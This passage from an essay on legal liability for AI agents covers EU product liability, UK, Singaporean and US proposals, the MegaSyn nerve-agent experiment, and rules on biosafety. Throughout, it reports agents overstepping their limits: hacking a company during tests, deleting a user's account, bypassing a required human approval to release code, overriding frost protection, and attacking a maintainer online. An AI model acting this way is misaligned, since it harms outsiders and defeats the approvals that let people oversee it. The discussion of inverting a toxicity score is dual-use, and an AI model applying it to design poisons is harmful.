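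Texas is lenient towards research. The attorney general cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, and a company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including tests in which staff try to make the system misbehave. The Act also creates a programme in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months. The programme only stops state officials from enforcing rules that the state has agreed to waive, though Pluribus News describes it as protecting companies from legal liability and regulatory enforcement. A stranger harmed by a test could still sue for negligence.

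### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone furthest in removing the need to prove fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and it treats software and AI systems as products even when they are not part of a device, as the Solicitors Journal explains. An agent already on sale by then stays under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new product.

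A victim has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Of the laws discussed here, the directive comes closest to settling who should pay when an agent does something nobody predicted.

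Makers have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. They must prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time, not just their own, was too limited to reveal the defect. A developer could hardly use this defence for an agent's general tendency to get round obstacles, because several companies and a government institute have now published evidence of it. The defence might work for a new kind of failure. Member states may remove it, within limits.

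The directive differs most from the rules in earlier sections in that it mostly leaves out the person who chose the agent's goal. It makes manufacturers and importers liable, and in some cases distributors and online marketplaces. Someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, but giving it a task is not enough. A florist who told an agent to buy roses would not be liable under the directive, however badly they worded the instructions. The florist's carelessness also would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer may be able to recover a share from the florist under national law. In California, by contrast, a defendant may use another person's fault to argue for a smaller share of the blame.

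#### Easier proof

Suppose a family tells the agent that runs their home's heating to cut the bills. The agent overrides the frost protection, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the furniture. Under ordinary negligence law, the family might have to find out what went wrong in the model's training, using records that only the developer has. The directive makes this easier in several ways.

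If the family presents enough facts to make their claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the family still find the system too complicated to explain after seeing the documents, they need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the damage. The court must then presume what they could not prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the family had disabled the frost protection themselves.

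#### The losses it leaves out

These advantages do not apply to most of the harm agents have done so far. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they did not use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they did not use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

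Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because it is a company. The gym member in Melbourne lost a place in a queue, and Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked online, faced damage to his reputation, but the directive covers neither kind of loss. The earlier case that fits the directive best is that of the user whose account a Claude model deleted during one of Anthropic's tests, if personal files were lost with it. The directive would matter much more if agents controlled more physical equipment.

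#### Open-source software and unreleased models

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes such a program for running agents is not liable under it. A company that offers a free program in return for users' personal data may be acting commercially, and so not be exempt. A business that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. The exemption also does not protect a company that supplies a commercial model to run inside a volunteer's program.

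A model that a laboratory has never released may also fall outside the directive, because a maker is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was never on sale, and OpenAI was testing it in its own laboratory. A claimant could argue that a model is "used" in Europe when its agents enter a European computer, but that stretches the definition.

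The answer is less certain for a laboratory in Paris that tests its own unreleased model. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and a company's product research could well count as commercial activity. Laboratories in different places might therefore face different rules for the same test and the same damage. A university would have a stronger argument than a company that its research was not commercial.

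### The AI Act's research exemption

The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance of any harm but does not itself give victims a claim for damages. It has two exemptions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. It excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

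Tests like those of 2026 are hard to classify under that distinction. A laboratory that deliberately gave its agents open internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did, would have trouble claiming that the test stayed inside a simulated environment. A company whose supposedly sealed test reached the internet could argue that the exemption still applied because it never meant to test anything in the real world. That reading is plausible, but it would favor a company that failed to check its internet connection over one that planned a test in the open and followed the rules for it.

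The exemption does not affect compensation in either case. The Act expressly leaves companies liable under ordinary law for damage they cause in real-world tests and in its supervised testing programmes, called regulatory sandboxes. A company in a sandbox that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can avoid fines under the Act, but must still pay for harm to outsiders.

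The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. In some cases, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and could have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The directive could have covered careless users and purely financial losses, which the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Ashurst's *AI* notes that lawmakers have not produced a clear approach to AI liability.

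A European who loses only money because of a careless user's AI agent must therefore rely on national law, which varies widely. French law requires people to compensate others for any damage they cause through their own fault, including financial loss. German tort law generally protects only certain interests, such as health and property, and covers purely financial loss only in limited circumstances.

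### The UK statement on autonomous acts

Britain has no equivalent of the new EU rules. Its strict liability for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, is likely to apply mainly where AI is part of a physical product, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether the rules should cover software. For now, most strangers harmed by an agent in England must prove negligence, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 is the most detailed guide to how they might do it.

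The taskforce considered whether an agent's own decision could break the chain of causation between a developer's carelessness and the harm, as some independent events do. HSF Kramer, a law firm that summarised the January draft, reports that an AI system's learning of new behaviour could in theory break the chain. The drafters expected courts to be slow to accept that, because public policy favours having a person to hold liable. The taskforce's final version still treats liability as highly likely unless the system's acts were of an unforeseeable kind, so English judges, without a statute, would reach much the same position as California.

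The taskforce thinks liability depends on what the system could do, how autonomous it was, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. Pinsent Masons takes this to mean that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The taskforce thinks developers are less likely to be liable when a criminal misuses their AI. It compares them to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when they do. A developer would probably be liable only if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The facts would have to be more extreme if the AI had a more general purpose.

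A knife is a poor comparison for an AI agent. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* argues that misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. An agent can also do most of the criminal's work, as Claude did in the espionage campaign of 2025, and its developer can often watch for misuse and cut off the criminal's access. English courts have shown some willingness to consider claims against suppliers for harm that others do with what they supplied. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, allegedly knowing that it would probably end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi shipbreaking yard, but the court decided only that the claim was arguable.

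The taskforce's views are hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, because its autonomy is a reason to hold the developer liable and its generality is a reason not to. The developer of a general model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses it could not have foreseen. That would not help the developer much in the Singapore group's example of Alice, whose agent hacked a cloud company to book a class, because booking a class is an ordinary use of a personal assistant. The developer would have a better argument if somebody had connected the same model to unusual industrial equipment.

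#### Evidence and updates

The taskforce also suggests that if a defendant's failure to keep records made it harder to find out what happened, a court may interpret the claimant's evidence generously or draw conclusions against the defendant. It adds that experts could run simulations with different instructions or safeguards to see whether the harm would still have occurred. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have already done something similar by replaying their own incidents. Although a laboratory's thorough test logs give a claimant useful evidence, the laboratory may be worse off if it keeps none.

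A developer may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously issued software updates to deal with risks. This could discourage companies from fixing their products. A&O Shearman thinks this risk is small, because a company that withholds a fix makes an accident more likely and gives the claimant an argument that it was careless.

The statement is of limited use for tests run by a government because, according to Whittaker, it excludes issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, as well as data protection. The taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further.

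#### The example of self-driving cars

Parliament has already made special rules for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victims of an accident and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

Interface's policy paper *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar approach to AI agents. It would sort them into five levels of autonomy, leaving most of the liability with the user at the lowest two and moving it towards the developer as the user's control decreases. The principle is reasonable but suits cars better, because an agent's users, unlike a car's passengers, often decide how much freedom it has. The person who deployed the agent that attacked Shambaugh told it to stop asking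 questions, and a scheme based only on the agent's autonomy might have reduced that person's liability as a result. Courts would also need to determine who had removed the supervision.

### Singapore's discussion paper

The lawyers convened by IMDA disagreed about whether anyone can foresee what an unpredictable agent will do. Some thought the unpredictability is itself foreseeable, since everyone now knows agents can behave unexpectedly. On that view, everyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent accepts the risk.

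That goes too far, because almost any harm would then be foreseeable. The paper itself notes that foreseeability would probably remain a problem unless somebody identified a particular type of harm. A user who knows only that an agent might do something strange does not know which precaution to take.

The argument is more convincing when limited to behaviour a company has already seen, and one of the group's own examples supports this narrower version. An agent had fixed a fault in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the change. A company that has seen this happen can foresee that an agent might do it again, and can make the step technically impossible to bypass.

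The group was also concerned that each company in the chain can disclaim responsibility by warning the next that agents are unpredictable, until the consumer bears the whole risk. It thought developers should not exaggerate an agent's reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer. Singapore already limits some unfair contract terms, but the group left open how much further the law should go.

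To help victims who cannot prove their case, members suggested cheaper ways of settling disputes, duties to keep records and legal presumptions like those in the EU directive. They disagreed about strict liability for some uses of agents. The paper recommends no particular policy and leaves out criminal law. The group included employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as academics and practising lawyers, so its lack of agreement on stricter liability for developers is not surprising.

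The paper covers agents that businesses and consumers already use. It leaves agents built on the most advanced models for further study and notes that the developer may hold more of the control over them. It therefore offers little direct guidance on laboratory tests, where one company may control nearly everything.

### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on liability for harm done by AI. The most important proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. Developers could also be liable without fault for an unreasonably dangerous product. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. The bill would bar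 developers from using their terms of service to escape liability unfairly.

The bill would cover more kinds of harm than the EU directive, including financial loss and damage to reputation. If an agent falsely accused a maintainer of taking bribes, he could try to show that the model's design was defective. He would have more difficulty using the bill against the person who ran the agent, because a deployer would be liable mainly for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. It is doubtful whether writing a combative personality into an agent's instructions counts as either. The maintainer would still depend on state law to sue a deployer who was only careless, and the bill would allow state law to be stricter than the federal rules.

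The RISE Act, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and where they fail. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. The bill is based on the assumption that a trained professional is checking the AI's work, which is much less likely to hold when an agent acts on its own.

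Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Unless Congress acts, an American harmed by an AI agent must rely mainly on state law.

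## A drug-design program set to look for toxic molecules

The laboratories that told AI agents to hack had a respectable reason, which was to learn what the agents could do. Two scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, had a similar reason for asking an AI program to look for poisons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to a 2021 conference to explain how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never considered the question and decided to run an experiment to answer it.

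They described the result in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with two co-authors who work on arms control. The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores each one on its predicted effects in the body. The search then moves towards molecules that score well. A molecule normally gains points for a useful medical effect and loses points for being toxic. Ekins and Urbina changed the scoring so that toxicity also earned points, and directed the search towards nerve agents.

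The run took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The run produced 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. The software predicted that many of the new molecules would be even more toxic than VX.

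The program needed no additional chemical data to search for toxic molecules, because software that predicts toxicity well enough to keep it out of medicines can also be used to find poisons. A developer could not remove that ability without making the program worse at designing safe drugs, so much of the responsibility has to rest with whoever sets the goal.

MegaSyn is not an AI agent, because it only produces a list of molecules and a person must decide what to do with it. This makes the case simpler than the hacking tests. The software searched for exactly what its users asked for, so nobody could blame it for an unexpected choice.

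### Who could have stopped the experiment

Nobody had to approve the experiment beforehand. At a workshop of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, Ekins said, "I own my own company, so I am the oversight" (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). He had no training in dual-use research, had not weighed the benefits against the risks and had no plan for limiting the danger. Some biological experiments of comparable danger need formal review, but this one involved only a computer.

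Outsiders reviewed the article before publication. In the slides for his talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the article before he and his coauthors submitted it. They had already left out sensitive details, and the journal's editors and reviewers cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal then accidentally released the article before telling them.

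The scientists set most of the other limits themselves. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins says they did not work out how to make the new molecules, and did not make or test any. They also decided not to narrow the list to the most promising candidates. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was real. Strangers later wrote to ask for the molecules, some hoping to design chemical weapons, and Ekins refused.

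### A ban that depends on purpose

The main international law on the subject is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which almost every country has joined. Its first article, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, forbids member states to develop, produce or keep chemical weapons. The national laws that put the treaty into effect cover individuals and companies.

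The Chemical Weapons Convention cannot ban every poison, because many have ordinary uses. Chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War, also disinfects drinking water. The treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons therefore counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The permitted purposes include medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. An experiment meant to warn arms-control officials fits the category of protection fairly well.

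The second test is that the types and quantities of the chemicals must be consistent with the permitted purpose. India's treaty authority, NACWC, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this guards against abuse of the test of intent. Somebody with a tonne of nerve agent in a warehouse cannot convincingly claim that it is for research. But a list of molecules in a computer file has no quantity to measure, so the treaty's objective test does very little in that case. The definition also covers chemicals, not designs for them. The word "develop" might still cover design work by someone who planned to build a weapon.

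The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* chapter makes it a crime to "knowingly" develop, produce, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. Its definition of a chemical weapon repeats the treaty's exception for permitted purposes. Ekins and Urbina had a permitted purpose and no chemical, so they do not appear to have committed this crime. But Ekins would have been in serious danger of prosecution if he had sent the list to someone he knew wanted to make a weapon.

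Courts have been wary of applying this law broadly. The Department of Justice defended its use against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such a local crime, which had caused a minor burn.

The company would have faced much stricter rules if it had made even a little VX. US regulations forbid private companies to produce the most tightly controlled chemicals for protective purposes. A good motive therefore doesn't excuse producing such a chemical, though someone who only designs a new one can rely almost completely on having had a good motive.

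Export controls restrict sharing information as well as goods, but running a program on one's own computer is not an export. Under US rules, emailing controlled technology abroad can require a licence. Two of the article's authors worked in Britain and Switzerland, so sending them the list might have raised the question of whether one was needed. Control lists cover whole families of nerve agents as well as individual chemicals, so a newly invented molecule similar to VX could already be covered. A company also needs a licence to send anything covered by the rules to a foreign recipient it knows is developing chemical weapons. In June 2022 Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials.

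### If the list had leaked

Suppose a thief had copied the list from the company's server, persuaded a laboratory to make one of the molecules, and poisoned commuters with it. Ekins and Urbina had deliberately told the program to find poisons, but they did not want anyone to die, and a death was far from certain. They would therefore not have caused the deaths intentionally or knowingly.

The researchers could be found reckless because they set out to show that the list was dangerous and knew that it was. But recklessness also requires an unjustified risk, and their protective purpose helps them on that point. A jury would weigh the value of the warning against how they had stored the list. Leaving it on a server they knew to be insecure would look reckless, and recklessly causing a death is manslaughter under the *Model Penal Code*. Forgetting that an old backup was online would more likely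 be negligence. If a skilled thief had broken into a well-protected machine, the researchers might not have been at fault at all.

Learned Hand's formula shows why storage matters so much. Suppose that keeping the list for a year creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack that does $1 billion of harm. The expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}000.$$

Deleting the file costs almost nothing, so keeping it is negligent unless it has some use worth more than $10,000. Deletion would remove only part of the danger, because the scientists would still know how to recreate the list. It is much harder to say whether they should have run the experiment at all. Without it, arms-control officials might have learned of the danger later, perhaps from an attack.

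#### Why neither intent nor negligence is enough

If liability depended only on whether the researchers wanted to hurt someone, Ekins and Urbina would not be liable even if they had posted the whole list online to make their warning more vivid. If a court instead took the program's goal as proof of its users' intent, it would treat them like terrorists, who would have given the program the same goal. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues that reviewers of dual-use research should consider not only intent but also how institutions organise and reward the work. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use*, which discusses this experiment, also argues that good intentions and better training are not enough.

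Negligence deals better with the open server, but it has other weaknesses.

| Who held the list | Rule that asks only about intent to harm | Rule that asks only about negligence |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who made it as a warning and stored it securely | Not liable | Probably not liable, even if the experiment was hardly worth the risk |
| A researcher who made it as a warning and left it on an open server | Not liable | Liable, if the victims can prove that the poisoner used it |
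| A company that made a similar list by accident and left it on an open server | Not liable | Liable only if it should have realised what the list was |

As the last two rows show, a drug company that had never thought about misuse could say in 2021 that hardly anyone in its field had either, but Ekins and Urbina could not, because they had gone looking for the danger. A negligence rule may therefore be hardest on the people who investigate a risk first, although other companies have had less excuse since the article appeared.

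It would also be difficult to prove that a poisoner had used the stolen list. The experiment relied on widely available data and methods, so the poisoner could have run a similar search instead. A victim's best evidence would be that the poison was a new molecule that appeared on the list and nowhere else.

Suing over the article would be harder still. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. The article, by contrast, is a warning that leaves out the sensitive details.

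A better rule could follow the treaty's two tests. A court or reviewer would ask whether the purpose was legitimate, and then whether the researcher created and kept more dangerous material than that purpose required. Ekins writes that rediscovering VX was "validation and a stopping point", and a stored list of 40,000 molecules was hardly necessary for the conference. A court or reviewer could ask the same about the hacking tests, including the UK AI Security Institute's decision to give its agents open internet access.

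Other people would share the blame for a poisoning. The poisoner would deserve most of it, but the laboratory that made the molecule would have had the last good chance to prevent the attack. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports the article's warning that companies offering chemical synthesis faced few checks.

### How far a list is from a weapon

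Several critics thought the article exaggerated the danger. A column in The Japan Times (2022) argued that the computer "merely churns out ideas", which somebody must still make and test. It cited the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who doubted that those steps would be worth the trouble for anyone wanting to do harm. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had often failed to turn theory into practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

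Ekins answers that the program found VX and close relatives of it, although none of them were in its training data. This is good evidence that the program was searching among the right kinds of molecules, but much weaker evidence about the thousands of new ones, whose toxicity is only a prediction. Many might be harmless or impossible to make. At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology said that the ability to filter designs matters more than the ability to generate them, because good filtering reduces the laboratory work. Ekins and Urbina stopped before the filtering step.

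The critics were probably right about 2022, when a would-be poisoner gained little from 40,000 untested ideas. Their point lowers the probability of harm in Hand's formula, perhaps by a great deal, but deleting the list would still have been worthwhile because it took so little effort. Turning a design into a substance may also be getting easier. In March 2026 an expert group reported in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that design software combined with remotely operated laboratories could in principle let someone create complex molecules without handling any chemicals. It added that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might then give only a partial picture.

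### Rules for AI design tools

The OPCW group cited the 2022 experiment and made several nonbinding proposals. It suggested that companies selling such software could verify their customers' identities, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. It also recommended that the OPCW keep a list of these companies and work with governments on warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries.

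Binding rules mostly apply to much larger systems. A 2023 US executive order required developers of very powerful models to report on safety and set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical weapons. It covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, far more than an old Mac could perform in its lifetime.

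Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that journals also lack a good general solution and that editors consult experts case by case. Stuart suggested publishing a model while withholding some of its data, but conceded that this would hamper legitimate users and that a determined criminal could retrain the model on other data.

Most of these proposals would control customers or readers, so they would not have stopped Ekins, who owned the program and had licensed it to nobody at the time. His later proposals come closer to doing so. He now wants oversight of computer-only research that could help someone design chemical or biological agents, and an assessment of benefits and risks before the work starts. He told the workshop that he would probably not have published the article if he had foreseen the consequences.

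## How dual-use and hazardous research is regulated

Sean Ekins did not need permission to use his own computer to search for nerve agents, but if he had applied for a federal grant to make a flu virus spread more easily, a review committee or the funding agency could have stopped him. US rules on dangerous biology rely mainly on permission beforehand and prompt reports afterwards. A scientist can therefore break them, and sometimes go to prison, without hurting anyone, whereas a negligence claim requires a victim who suffered a loss.

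Conditions on federal grants control which experiments scientists may do. The Select Agent rules, which carry criminal penalties, control who may hold the most dangerous organisms and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes other safeguards, such as safety practices for work with altered genetic material and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

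### The 2024 policy, from proposal to breach

*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three earlier policies on dual-use research. Such research is done for a good purpose, but someone could also use its results or methods to do serious harm. The policy divided the work it covered into two categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
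| Agents | Those under the Select Agent rules, and most others that need high-containment laboratories | Any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that the experiment might make capable of one |
| Experiments | Nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen resist drugs or harder to detect | Making it more contagious, more harmful or better at escaping immunity in humans, or reviving an extinct one |
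| Reviewers | The institution's committee, then the funding agency | The same, plus a panel in the department above the agency |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every six months |

An experiment fell under the policy if experts would expect one of these outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". The experts did not have to be confident that the outcome would happen, but a possible but very unlikely outcome did not count. Scientists had to make this judgment before starting an experiment, whereas a court deciding a negligence case asks much the same question about foreseeability, usually years after an accident.

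The scientist leading the project made the first assessment. An institutional committee of at least five people then checked it, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. Members with a financial interest in the project had to step aside. For Category 2, the officials on the departmental panel could not report directly to the head of the agency that might fund the work, and they had to consider whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The panel only made recommendations, and the experiment could not begin until the funding agency approved it.

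If a project unexpectedly turned out to be dangerous, the scientist had to stop and go through the same review. The institution had 30 days to report any failure to follow the policy. It could lose the grant over a breach, along with future federal money for its other biological research, even if nothing had escaped.

The policy only encouraged institutions to review purely computational work. An experiment like Ekins's could still have gone ahead with no review at all.

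### The order of May 2025 and its replacement policy

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), gave them 120 days. It also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could cause serious harm by making a pathogen more contagious or more damaging.

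The order made the financial penalties much more specific. Every federal grant or contract for biological research must now provide that a violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility for federal funding for such research. An employee's violation may also count as the employer's, which resembles vicarious liability.

Recipients must also agree that obeying the rules is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term that could cost a university even more. The wording comes from the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. A university that knowingly made a false statement about its compliance could owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. An employee who exposed the false statement could bring the case and keep a share of the money.

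The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was released on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work with any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a change in which species the agent infects. Borderline projects can still receive funding if a single independent body finds that they fall outside the ban.

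A scientist who accidentally gets banned results must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects are harmless. These audits address a weakness in the 2024 system, which relied heavily on scientists to flag their own work.

The ban does not cover purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor developments in AI and biology instead.

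The new system was still incomplete at the last public update. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, which puts the deadline at either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, adopted the shorter period in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) and is keeping suspect projects paused until its own requirements are ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance. About 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

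### The Select Agent rules

The Select Agent rules apply to anyone in the United States who holds a listed organism or toxin, whoever pays for the work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) lists the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin, among others. A laboratory must register before possessing any of them. Small amounts of a toxin are exempt, up to a gram of ricin in the 2017 edition but only a milligram of botulinum toxin. Anyone who passes on an exempt amount must still record who the recipient is and why they legitimately need it.

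Each registered laboratory must have a Responsible Official. According to the text reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, this person must have authority to act for the laboratory, be physically present there and be able to respond quickly to an incident. The government must approve the official after a security check. Under the current rules on eCFR, the government's online edition, a laboratory whose official leaves may keep working with its agents only if it appoints another approved person. The FBI also checks everyone else who will have access to the agents. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions.

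A laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of a regulated pathogen or toxin must report it immediately, even if it has already recovered the material (CustomsMobile's *Notification of theft, loss, or release* reproduces the rule). In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) halted Texas A&M University's work with these agents after learning that it had not reported a worker's infection with *Brucella* bacteria. The university later paid $1 million.

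Federal criminal law distinguishes between people who hold a dangerous agent without the right paperwork and people who want to use it.

| Conduct | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly possessing a listed agent without the required registration | 5 years |
| Possessing a listed agent despite belonging to an excluded group | 10 years |
| Knowingly possessing any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | 10 years |
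| Knowingly possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon | Life |

The third offence resembles the chemical weapons treaty's test, which also depends on types and quantities. The first offence is more unusual, because a well-meaning scientist with an excellent safety record can commit it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was in danger. US law has no similar offence for running an unrestrained hacking agent in an unregistered laboratory.

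### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler, a plague expert at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock, Texas, to look for them. Butler then signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew the statement. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI, smuggling plague samples into the country and defrauding his university.

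In December 2003 a jury convicted him on 47 counts and acquitted him of the rest, including the charge of lying about the vials. Forty-four of the convictions concerned money, mainly payments from drug companies for clinical trials that he had kept from the university. The other three concerned a package of plague samples that he had sent to a colleague in Tanzania without the required export licence and with a misleading description. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005.

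The jury did not convict Butler of any charge related to the missing plague vials, although he is sometimes described as a scientist who went to prison over them. His three shipping convictions show that rules set in advance can be enforced even when nobody is injured. Nobody caught plague from the package, and the samples had a legitimate medical use, but neither fact was a defence.

The investigation of Butler began because his laboratory had reported a problem, and in 2003 the presidents of two of the US National Academies warned the attorney general that his treatment could discourage other scientists. A duty to report works badly if the people who must report expect a criminal investigation in return. But a complete amnesty would let a laboratory excuse almost anything by confessing to it. It is better to punish a failure to report more severely than an honest mistake reported at once.

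### Germany's licence to work with pathogens

Under Germany's Infection Protection Act, anyone who wants to keep, supply or work with human pathogens generally needs a licence from the local authority, regardless of who funds the work. Applicants must have a relevant degree and at least two years' supervised experience working with pathogens, and the authority refuses people it considers unreliable. Exceptions include some routine diagnosis by doctors.

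Colleagues may work under the licence-holder's supervision without their own licences, which leaves an identifiable expert in charge. The laboratory must also notify the authority at least 30 days before it starts, and the authority must forbid the work if unsuitable premises would endanger public health. Working without a licence is punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to one year if the offender was careless, even if nobody falls ill. Compensation is handled separately, and another German law imposes liability without fault for genetic engineering.

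The German system covers far more pathogens than the Select Agent list, but its penalties are lighter. It also focuses less on dual use, because a qualified person in a suitable laboratory can get permission without a panel deciding whether the experiment is worth its risks. The German licence is better than the US grant rules at stopping even sensible work in an unsuitable laboratory, but the grant rules would catch a reckless experiment planned at a well-run one.

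### AI accounts on a Reddit forum

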